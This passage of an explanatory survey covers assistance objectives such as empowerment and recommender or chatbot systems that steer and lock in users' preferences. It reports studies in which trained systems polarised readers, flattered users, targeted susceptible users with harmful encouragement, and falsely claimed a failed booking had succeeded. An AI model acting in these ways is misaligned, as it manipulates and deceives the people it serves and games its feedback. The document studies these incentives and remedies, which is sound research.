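Every method described so far keeps some options or information from the person, which may leave her better or worse off. The menu example suggests comparing how often the assistant would remove what she wants with how often she would choose badly from the full list. An assistant that assumes people choose worse than they do will filter too much. Filtering also does more harm than these rates indicate if she is still discovering her tastes, as in the assistive bandit.

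Removing a dish is also less risky if she can get the full menu back. If she asks for it half the time when her favourite is missing, removing a dish is worthwhile as long as the chance of removing her favourite is below about 35%, instead of 21%. If she always asked, the short menu would never be worse on average. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* similarly recommends that designers show users when an assistant interferes and let them override it. An override is useful only if she knows that something is missing, and she needs to know the filtering rule to learn anything from what was left out.

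The assistants in the observation-interference paper all share the person's reward, so they hide things only for her benefit. An assistant scored differently can harm her with the same actions. The assistant in the earlier example earned points for predicting her order, so it gained by leaving only bread on the menu, however well she chose. A designer can't tell from a short menu alone which kind of assistant produced it, but changing the person's skill can help distinguish them. A helpful assistant should lengthen the menu as she gets better at choosing, while one scored on prediction would have no reason to.

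### Rewarding the assistant for keeping options open

Some researchers propose scoring an assistant on how much a person can affect what happens, instead of on how well it satisfies her. They call this quantity empowerment. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as

empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(a; s′ | s),

where s is the present state, a is a sequence of her actions, s′ is the state that results, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that the actions reveal about the result. The maximum runs over all the ways she could choose her actions. If every sequence of actions leads to a definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results she can reach.

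A kitchen that serves whichever of three dishes she orders gives her about 1.6 bits, and one with two dishes gives her 1 bit. If the kitchen serves curry no matter what she orders, she has 0 bits, however long the menu is. This score does not depend on θ, so the assistant gains nothing by making her tastes more predictable or easier to satisfy. It also loses by removing any dish, even one whose removal would have raised her enjoyment from 1.58 to 1.73.

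Computing empowerment exactly is too slow for most uses. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) uses a rough substitute, which simulates ten random sequences of actions from the present state and measures how widely the final positions vary. The researchers tested this with 20 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot, which could not see the flags, adjusted the player's controls. Players landed 17% of the time with a copilot trained only on successful landings, and 33% of the time when a small reward for empowerment was added, because the copilot learned to keep the craft slow and stable. Players also said the added reward made parts of the task easier. They tended to report more control over the craft, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for the number of questions.

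Du and colleagues also compared empowerment with goal inference, in which the assistant works out what the person is trying to reach. In a simulated grid with a person trapped by blocks in the centre, the empowerment assistant always succeeded. Goal inference also always succeeded, and was faster, when the assistant's list of two possible goals included the true one. When the true goal was missing from the list, goal inference succeeded only 55% of the time, and some failures happened because the assistant put a block on top of the goal.

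### Helping people write code

The 2005 definition of empowerment measures how much effect a person could have if she chose her actions to maximize it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead measures effective empowerment, which is how much information her actual actions carry about future states, summed over time. This is easier to estimate from data. In one layout of *Overcooked*, an assistant trained to increase effective empowerment earned 91 points with a simulated partner, compared with 39 for an assistant that inferred the partner's reward. An assistant that moved at random earned 69, so the reward-inferring assistant was a weak baseline.

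*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code while someone types. A person's next action cannot carry more information about the future than there is uncertainty about that action. Typing predictable text therefore gives the writer almost no influence over what follows, so the assistant may as well write it. For each program in the training data, the method picks a point in the text and finds the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability. It then trains the assistant to suggest that continuation and stop, leaving the next real decision to the programmer.

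In simulations where a second language model played the programmer, this training more than doubled the share of problems solved with the smallest assistant, compared with the best alternative. Ellis and colleagues also ran a study with 18 programmers, who did not know whether they were using the trained assistant or one without this training, whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text).

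| | Empowerment assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers who preferred it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The study is good evidence that programmers like an assistant that stops when it is unsure what comes next. It is weaker evidence for empowerment as a general goal, because the training rule measures only how predictable the text is, not how much control the programmer has. The tasks were also short competition problems.

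A person who orders curry every night has zero effective empowerment, even with a hundred dishes on the menu, because her order is completely predictable. Someone who orders each of three dishes equally often has 1.6 bits. An assistant scored on effective empowerment could therefore gain by making the curry eater's tastes less settled. This is the opposite of the incentive to make her predictable, but it may be no better for her, because the formula doesn't distinguish a person who is exploring from one who can't make up her mind.

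### Options that nobody values

Empowerment counts every outcome a person can bring about, whether or not anyone would want it. Suppose one kitchen serves a person any of three dishes on request, and another serves her only bread but lets her choose among 1,000 plate colours. The first gives her 1.6 bits of empowerment and the second about 10, so an assistant that maximises empowerment would build the second. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that no level of empowerment, however high, guarantees that she can reach any of her goals, although she must have high empowerment if she can reliably reach every goal she might have.

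Researchers have also considered a score that rises when an observer could tell from events which goal a person was pursuing. A kitchen that gave custard to everyone who ordered curry, bread to everyone who ordered custard and curry to everyone who ordered bread would get the highest score, since each dish served reveals the order. Nobody would get the dish they wanted unless they noticed the pattern and changed how they ordered.

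Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, offer a measure that avoids both problems. For each goal on a list, it takes the probability that she would reach the goal if she tried and raises it to a power greater than 1. It then adds up the results and takes the logarithm. With a power of 2, a goal she is certain to reach adds 1 to the sum, while two goals she has an even chance of reaching add 0.5 together. If the list contained only the three dishes, the plate colours would not count. But the designer has to write the list, and so again has to decide what people might want, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of these measures is a safe goal for an AI system by itself.

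*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves a link between effective empowerment and reward, but the link has a similar weakness. It holds when the assistant looks far enough ahead and the person is equally likely to care about any state of the world. Real people care about some outcomes far more than others, and often want things that reduce their options. The paper gives the example of a family that has far fewer choices of holiday after having a child. In the study by Du and colleagues, a copilot with too much weight on empowerment kept the spacecraft hovering and would not let the player land.

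### Empowering one person at another's expense

An assistant that widens one person's options may narrow someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 400 randomly generated grids of 25 squares, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that moves boxes. It counted a bystander as disempowered if she had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

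Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27–56% of grids, depending on what the assistant could do. In one grid, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the game. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

Assistants that inferred the user's goal instead of maximising empowerment also disempowered the bystander, in 49–96% of grids. The rate was highest when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated her movements as noise that made the user's goal harder to infer, and froze her to remove it. If they are right, it made the bystander more predictable in order to serve its user. The assistants that maximised empowerment had less reason to do this, because their calculations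 assumed that the bystander moved at random.

These figures measure how often bystanders lost influence, regardless of how much they lost. When Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander gained in 52% of the grids where she had previously lost, and the rest showed no significant change. But the user reached her goals significantly less often.

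Adding the two together also does not settle whose options should count for more. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a total that rises whenever power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one. An assistant scored this way would usually gain more by freeing a trapped bystander than by clearing one more square for a user who can already move freely.

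## Steering people toward wants that are easier to satisfy

An assistant that hides a dish or blocks a trial doesn't change the diner's tastes. If its actions can also change her tastes, it may gain by giving her ones that suit it better. People have worried about this most with news feeds and video sites. Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, argues that algorithms that pursue clicks over the long term will "learn to manipulate humans to make them more predictable in their clicking behaviour". He supports the claim with a 2019 magazine article he co-wrote, not with an experiment.

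Both incentives apply to a news feed. If a reader who switches between politics and sport comes to want only politics, the feed gains because it no longer has to predict which topic the reader wants. If that reader then goes from clicking on 40% of political headlines to clicking on 90%, the feed gains again because the reader has become easier to satisfy.

Russell blames fixed objectives, such as clicks, for AI systems manipulating people to make them more predictable, and he wants to replace those objectives with assistance games. But he also says assistance games leave open how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

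### A model in which wants can change

The DR-MDP, in which Carroll and colleagues let a system's actions change θ, makes it possible to calculate when it pays to make a person easier to satisfy. Like CIRL, it has states s and actions a. It also has:

- a set Θ of possible values of θ;
- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next state and the next θ;
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ.

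Here θ includes tastes, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person rates a step, so it changes even when a diner merely discovers that she likes okra.

Two values of θ can rate the same step differently, so the designer has to choose which rating counts. One choice is real-time reward, which uses the preferences of the moment:

U_RT = Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), summing over steps t = 0 to H − 1,

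where H is the horizon. A designer can end up with this score without meaning to. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's behaviour to raise its total reward, and a recommender that learns this way from clicks is in effect maximising real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as she is when she clicks.

Take Bob and the conspiracy videos. At first he rates being shown one at −100. Showing him one makes him a conspiracy theorist, who rates the next at +100, and leaving him alone turns him back. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him videos for n steps scores

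−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2).

Converting him loses 100 over one step, breaks even over two and gains 100 over three. A feed that looks three or more steps ahead therefore does best by converting him, although he would have refused at the start. Scoring every step by his initial preferences would remove this incentive, but it has other problems, which the next section covers.

Many systems use a discount factor γ instead of a fixed horizon, so that a reward k steps away counts γ^k times as much as one now. Converting Bob then scores −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ), which is positive whenever γ is above one half, and designers usually choose values much closer to 1. If the converted Bob rated the videos at only +1, though, the total without discounting would not become positive until the 102nd step.

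A short horizon keeps the feed from converting Bob, but it does not help him once he has changed. If he became a conspiracy theorist through a friend, even a feed with a one-step horizon would show him a conspiracy video, because he would now rate it at +100.

### When a longer horizon adds the incentive and when it removes it

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a policy π_noop that does nothing. A policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the sequences of θ that she goes through. A score creates an incentive to influence her if every policy π* that maximises it does this:

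P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π*) ≠ P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop) for every optimal π*.

They prove a theorem for a simple class of cases. The person starts with preferences θ₀, one particular action changes them to θ₁, nothing changes them back, and chance plays no part. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step in the long run. Suppose some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, θ₀) > ε,

where the maximum runs over the policies π₀ that never change her preferences, and ε is a positive number. Real-time reward then creates an incentive to influence her once the horizon is long enough.

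If the changed person would yield more reward per step than the unchanged person ever could, a system that looks far enough ahead will change her. Changing her loses a limited amount of reward once, while the gain adds up with every step and eventually exceeds the loss. The theorem does not say how far ahead the system must look for this to happen. It also assumes that the change is permanent. If she drifts back to her old preferences, the system has to influence her repeatedly, which may lose more reward than it gains.

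The system in the theorem already knows the person's preferences and how each action will change them, so the theorem concerns only the incentive to make her easier to satisfy.

Some changes make a person harder to satisfy, and a longer horizon can remove the incentive to cause them. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a clickbait headline gets more engagement now but leaves the reader disillusioned with the feed, so she engages less afterwards. Suppose a trusting reader gives the feed a reward of 1 for an honest headline and 1.5 for clickbait, while a disillusioned reader gives 0.5 for either. A feed that plans one headline ahead shows clickbait immediately. A feed that plans two ahead gets a total of 2 if it starts with clickbait and 2.5 if it shows an honest headline first and clickbait second, so it starts with the honest one. If it replans before each headline, it never shows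 clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

Optimising over a longer period would address clickbait better than it would address Bob's case. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that training chatbots on short-term signals, such as ratings of a conversation, risks favouring instant gratification over people's long-term welfare, and it calls for methods that account for longer-term effects. These would help where the harm eventually lowers the score. But Bob's ratings go up after the harm, so a system that maximised his total ratings over a longer period would have a stronger incentive to convert him.

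Whether an algorithm steers a person can also depend on how far ahead she plans. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user who can teach an engagement-maximising algorithm what she really wants, but only by giving up some enjoyment now. She can steer the algorithm towards her true interests if she plans further ahead than the critical horizon for her type of user. Otherwise, the algorithm in effect aligns her with its own objective.

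*MONA* (2025) proposes a way to keep a system's horizon short without losing all foresight. The system learns from the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In Bob's case, the first video would score −100 plus whatever value the overseer put on turning him into a conspiracy theorist, and his later ratings of +100 would not count towards that decision. The system would then steer people only in ways the overseer approved of, so the result depends on the overseer's judgement.

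### A recommender that moved its users' tastes

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses simulated users to test whether a learning algorithm would discover by itself that it can gain by steering people toward wants that are easier to satisfy. Each user's taste is a direction, measured in degrees, and she values an item more the better it matches her taste. At each step the recommender offers a list of items, and she is more likely to choose the ones she values more (a "Boltzmann-rational" choice). Her taste then shifts. Users drift toward tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, but they also want to keep enjoying what they like now, which works against the drift.

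Carroll and colleagues started all the users with tastes near 130°. They made the reliability of a user's choices, β, depend on her taste, with a peak of β = 1 at 80° and a higher peak of β = 4 at 270°. A user picks an item worth 1 to her over an item worth 0 about 73% of the time when β = 1 and about 98% of the time when β = 4. A recommender therefore gets more engagement from people whose tastes lie near a peak.

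Carroll and colleagues compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximised engagement at the current step, with one that learned to maximise total engagement over time. The long-horizon recommender drove users strongly away from their initial tastes and concentrated them in one region. The short-sighted one moved them in the same direction, but much less. Under a random recommender, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted towards the opposite peak. They used the shifts under the random recommender as a stand-in for how tastes would evolve naturally.

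They then scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with the random recommender. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
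| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but the items its users chose had slightly negative value when measured by the preferences those users started with.

The penalised recommenders maximised the sum of all three scores, with equal weights. An item therefore scored highest if it suited the user's current tastes, her initial tastes, and the tastes she would have developed with the random recommender. With this penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept people much closer to their initial tastes. It got 30% less engagement than it did without the penalty, but only 8% less than the unpenalised short-sighted recommender. That small gap is more informative than its high scores in the last two columns, which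 it was trained on.

A company could not compute these scores directly, because it never observes its users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to infer preferences from records of what users saw and chose. The network's estimates put the recommenders in the right order but overestimated the unpenalised long-horizon one, whose score by initial preferences was estimated at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. The penalty still worked when the recommender trained only on users simulated with this network. The penalised recommender then scored 5.48 for engagement and 5.61 by initial preferences.

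The results are evidence that a standard learning algorithm finds and uses an incentive to manipulate preferences when one exists, even though nobody tells it how tastes change. They do not show that real tastes contain regions like these. Carroll and colleagues say they chose the setup so that a learning system would act on this incentive, and that not all real settings will have that property.

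The paper introduces the problem as one of making preferences easier to satisfy, but in its simulation the incentive to change users comes from predictability. Users near a peak choose more reliably, which would help the recommender even with exact information about everyone's tastes. It would help much less if the recommender could show each user only her best item, so the recommender has a stronger incentive to change users when it cannot narrow the list.

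A penalty also allows the system to shift a person's tastes a lot if that raises engagement enough. Kanwal and Tran instead propose two caps, one on how far a system may move a person's preferences in total, compared with a baseline policy, and one on how far it may move them in a single step. The system could not exceed either cap, however much engagement it would gain.

### Training methods that hide or reveal the incentive

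A system's score can reward steering people even if the system never learns to do it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "hidden" when a learner behaves as if the incentive did not exist, and "revealed" when the learner would act on it given enough capacity and training. They found that changing the training method can reveal an incentive even if the score stays the same.

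One test is a game that an agent plays against its own past. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a whole point in the next round. An agent that cares only about the present round should never cooperate, so a designer who wants an agent to ignore the future can check whether it cooperates. In a second test, a system predicts two random numbers that average zero. Guessing zero for both is best in any one round. But if its second guess is above 0.5, the first number stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. The system can therefore gain by making a worse prediction now to get an easier one later.

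Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With this addition, agents often failed the tests, especially in large populations. Each learner was still short-sighted, but selection favoured those that had made their later situation easier.

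Some agents failed even when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a round ago, and so has just received the extra point. Selection then favors cooperating agents even though it doesn't take future rewards into account. The same correlation misled a simple learning algorithm that used no selection and was set to ignore all future rewards. It kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

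They also modelled a news site that scores its recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks. Showing users an article raises their interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see become less likely to return. The recommender can therefore raise its score by changing people's interests or by driving away users whose clicks it predicts badly. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but interests drifted further and the mix of users changed sooner. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. Population-based training increased drift only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and reduced it below that level.

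The incentive here is almost entirely to have predictable users, because the score counts correct predictions, not enjoyment. The example also shows that a site can end up with more predictable users without changing anyone, by losing the less predictable ones.

The researchers tried to hide the incentive again by rotating learners among several copies of the environment, so that whatever one learner invested would benefit the next. This brought behaviour close to normal in the two simple tests, though agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when the population was small and selection happened after every round. It did not work well on the news site. Drift is built into that simulation, so the experiment is evidence about the effect of the training method, not about how much real readers drift.

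Companies can select among systems in this way without using population-based training. A company that tests several versions of a feed and keeps the one with the most clicks after a month is selecting for clicks over the whole month, even if each version optimizes only for the next click.

### Polarising readers to win later clicks

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use a causal diagram to trace the incentive. A recommendation affects the user's opinions, her opinions affect which later recommendations she clicks on, and those clicks are the reward. They call user tampering "learnable" if the system can raise its reward along this path. They say a system "exploits" it if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations did not affect opinions.

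In their simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on an article from either of the other sources. Seeing an article from the opposing side raises her chance of clicking on articles from her own side, up to 75%. The researchers based this effect on studies of social media users who became more polarised after seeing opposing views, but simplified it heavily.

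Showing her only left-wing articles would earn 12 clicks on average. Suppose eight right-wing articles were enough to take her to the 75% limit (a figure chosen for illustration). Those eight would earn 0.8 clicks, and 22 left-wing articles afterwards would earn 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

The trained recommender found a strategy of this kind. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter showing left-wing and centrist articles to find out what they liked. It then showed mainly right-wing articles in the second quarter, which they rarely clicked on, and mainly left-wing ones in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and also used the strategy on kinds of users that were not in its training. It showed centrists, who had no opposing side to react against, what they already preferred.

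The first stage of this strategy is ordinary learning, which makes the user more predictable to the system without changing her. The second stage changes her so that she is easier to satisfy. Rescaling rewards, as in the dinner example, would remove the gain from the second stage but not from the first.

A crude alternative policy, which chose sources at random for the first ten articles and then kept to whichever had earned the most clicks on average, earned about as much reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the recommender settled on the polarising strategy every time they retrained it, although a policy not designed to polarise anyone did almost as well. It is also mildly encouraging, because designers could apparently forbid the polarising strategy with little loss of reward. However, the alternative policy's random choices at the start would also polarise some users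 by accident.

Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that remedies designed for reward tampering, including the counterfactual agent, would prevent this kind of steering. An agent that tampers with its reward changes the rule that scores it, but a recommender that steers people changes the person while the rule stays at one point per click. Those remedies also assume that a person's hidden preferences leave no trace in the next observed state. A recommender's record of clicks is such a trace, and the system could not learn without it.

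### Language models that learn from user feedback

Chatbots can also learn from user feedback, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects language models that have already had safety training. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. It also played the users and rated the replies, except in one setting, where GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings. In each round of training, the model learned from the conversations with the best and worst ratings.

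The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds, in four settings:

- As a life coach, it encouraged users who wanted an excuse to take drugs or commit violence.
- On political questions, it agreed strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks. The simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly.
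- When its booking tool failed, it said that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

In the first two settings, the model satisfies wants the user already has, which is flattery rather than steering. The other two are much closer to steering. A user who decides to smoke becomes easier to please for the rest of the conversation. When the tool is broken, the model can't satisfy a user who wants a ticket to New York unless she stops wanting to go. In one reply, the model asked, "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

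The researchers also tried filtering out harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to discourage the user more often. The filter could detect lies more easily than discouraging remarks. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

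In another version of the life-coach setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It scored no differently from the original model on the standard tests. Averages across all users would therefore be a poor way to detect steering that is rewarded by only a few people.

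The conversations in training had only one or two steps. According to the theory, longer conversations should give the model more opportunity to influence users, but Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harm with conversations of up to ten steps. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence against the theory.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of these settings with 11 open models of between 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies and half did not. The researchers measured how much more harmful each model became with the first group. The correlation with model size ran in different directions:

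| Setting | Correlation between model size and harm to susceptible users |
|---|---|
| Life coach | −0.84 |
| Advice on trying something harmful | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models were therefore safer as life coaches but more harmful in the other two settings. In further experiments, the difference came from features such as whether the prompt cast the model as a therapist and how openly the prompt described the user's weaknesses. Most standard safety tests did not predict which models would turn harmful, but a test for flattery did in settings where the model had to work out what the user wanted to hear.

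The training method also mattered. Williams and colleagues picked the ten best and ten worst of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if a user rated it highly. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so the model could learn only from behaviour it already produced fairly often. They conclude that this limit gives a safety-trained model some protection, but that other training methods can bypass it. All of these models are small by 2026 standards, so a trend among them is weak evidence about the largest systems.

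Models can also learn to persuade people without changing what those people want in any lasting way. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that simulated audiences would prefer. Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, which covered five kinds of content, including false product claims and disinformation. One model's share of social media posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while its win rate against its untrained version reached 57.5%. The other model's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Real people chose the trained model's product description over the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). The experiment measured single choices, so it shows that such training makes messages more persuasive but not that it changes people's tastes.

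Training on reactions from real users has had smaller but similar side effects. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a chatbot learned that users often reacted with a heart to messages such as "bye, sending love!". In the version that gave the most weight to user reactions, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users of another production chatbot seldom give a thumbs up to a clarifying question but do react to the final answer. A model that predicts thumbs-up ratings therefore scores long answers above clarifying questions. Asking is the honest way for an assistant to reduce its uncertainty about what users want, so a score that penalises questions strengthens the incentive to reduce it in other ways.

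Simulated users may also misrepresent how people and models influence each other. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared models' conversations with people to their conversations with simulated users. The simulated users flattered the model heavily from their first reply and increasingly after that, whereas people's flattery rose only gently. When a simulated user became more flattering, the model became less so in its next reply, but in conversations with people, flattery on either side led to more on the other. An experiment with simulated users could therefore overstate how readily users reward flattery at the start and miss how it builds up between a model and a real person.

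## Preference lock-in and the attempts to avoid it

In the dinner example, scoring the assistant by the tastes its user had before it arrived removed both of its reasons to influence her. But people change their minds, and an assistant that keeps serving someone's old tastes can hold that person to them.

Preference lock-in here means that a person's preferences, or the assistant's target, stay in place when she would otherwise have revised them. The term "lock-in" comes from debates about whole societies, where the fear is that advanced AI could permanently fix a civilisation's values. Carroll and colleagues apply it to a single person whom an AI system "unnaturally" keeps at a particular set of preferences.

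The simplest way to lock in preferences is to never update the assistant's training target. Suppose a company learns a customer's tastes in January, trains an assistant to serve them and never checks again. If she has stopped liking curry by June, the assistant will keep giving it to her.

An assistant may also keep a person's tastes from changing because stable tastes are easier to satisfy. Suppose her taste would otherwise change every evening. With the numbers used earlier, asking her each night loses 2 of a possible 9 points. If her taste never changed, the assistant would need to ask only once. So it gains by keeping her away from new restaurants and adventurous friends, if doing so loses fewer than 2 points a night.

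Lock-in can also build up without any planning, when people and systems keep learning from each other. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model users whose tastes move towards recommendations they like and away from ones they dislike. If a system settles on recommending the item closest to each user's taste, that taste comes to match the item. In this model, if a thousand people with slightly different tastes had only three kinds of film to watch, they would end up with only three tastes. A company that then retrained its system on their viewing would find demand for only those three kinds. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, note that after repeated retraining it is hard to know whether the system has learned about its users, the users have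 changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

### Scoring by the preferences someone started with

Written out, the initial reward is

U_IR = Σ R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), summing over steps t = 0 to H − 1.

It differs from real-time reward only in using θ_0, the person's preferences at the start, at every step.

In the earlier example, Bob rates his first conspiracy video at −100 and later ones at +100, but his original preferences return when the feed stops showing them to him. If the feed starts before he has seen any, it scores every conspiracy video at −100 and never shows him one.

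If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the feed, it permanently scores every conspiracy video at +100. It shows him one at each step, and the videos keep him a conspiracy theorist. If a friend then persuades him to give up those beliefs, Bob would rate the next video at −100, but his current rating doesn't affect the score. The feed still scores the video at +100, so it shows it to him and converts him back.

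Asking Bob again from time to time would help if his friend had changed his mind, because the feed would learn of the change and stop showing him the videos. It doesn't help if he is still converted, because each month he truthfully asks for more videos, and watching them ensures that he gives the same answer the next month.

In a similar case from Carroll and colleagues, a company learns what a man called Charlie wants from a therapy chatbot at a time when he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. It then trains the chatbot on long simulated conversations to earn high ratings from Charlie as he was at that time. The chatbot may learn to encourage those patterns, even if he would soon have questioned them himself.

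The assistant may also work to prevent a change in preferences. In the *Overcooked* example, a robot blocked the plates so that the player would come to like onions. Suppose the robot is instead scored by her initial taste for plates. While crossing the kitchen, she notices that she could help the team by dropping an onion into a pot on her way back. The robot gains by blocking the onions, because handling one would start to change her taste and she would then carry fewer plates.

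### When initial reward pushes people away from where they started

An assistant scored by someone's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. Derek, for example, wants to be a poet but would dislike the life. Initial reward gives his assistant a reason to push him into poetry and keep him there, because the ambitious Derek rates every day of writing highly. Once he is a poet, he rates each of those days at −10, so his total falls without limit while the assistant's score keeps rising.

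Asking again does help Derek, because as an unhappy poet he would tell the assistant to stop. But in this example his ambition returns once he stops writing, so an assistant that always followed his latest answer would push him back into poetry.

Carroll and colleagues add a less plausible case that isolates the mechanism. A man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant scored by his initial target can get him to two units by frightening him about dehydration until he aims for three. The result gets a perfect score of 0 by his initial target but −5 by his new one, which is worse than the −1 he started with because he is now anxious and still falling short.

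Initial reward, which judges outcomes by what a person wanted at the start, removes the assistant's incentive to make her wants easier to satisfy. But it still allows the assistant to change her whenever that helps bring about something she used to want.

### Eight ways to choose whose ratings count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight scoring rules, including real-time and initial reward. The table applies them to Bob and Derek, assuming the assistant plans several steps ahead unless the rule specifies otherwise.

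| Rule | Whose ratings count | Bob before any videos | Bob already converted | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts him | Keeps showing videos | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Keeps showing videos | Pushes him to write |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Keeps showing videos | Pushes him to write |
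| Natural-shift reward | The person she would have become without the assistant | Leaves him alone | Depends on replanning | Pushes him to write |
| Ban on influence | The person at each moment, but her preferences must evolve as they would have anyway | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| One-step horizon | The person now, for one step | Leaves him alone | Keeps showing videos | Pushes him to write |
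| Privileged reward | One version that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| Unanimous improvement | Every version, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

A good remedy has to prevent steering and lock-in at once. For Bob, that means not converting him and not keeping him converted.

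**Final reward** does worst. Even a feed that plans one step ahead converts Bob, because he rates the video after it has changed him. With Derek, the plan that earns the most reward is to keep him writing until the last step and then let him stop. His ambition returns, and he then approves of a period that he hated at the time. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles final reward. A rater judges a reply after reading it, so the model may learn to win her over with flattery or by hiding information.

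**Natural-shift reward** is close to the counterfactual score, and the simulated recommender's penalty used the same idea. For a converted Bob, only the first video scores +100, because without the feed he would have recovered by the next step. A feed that fixes its plan at the start therefore shows one video and stops, but a feed that replans before each step never stops, because Bob is converted each time it replans and the next video again scores +100. Natural-shift reward doesn't protect Derek either, since he would have stayed ambitious without the assistant.

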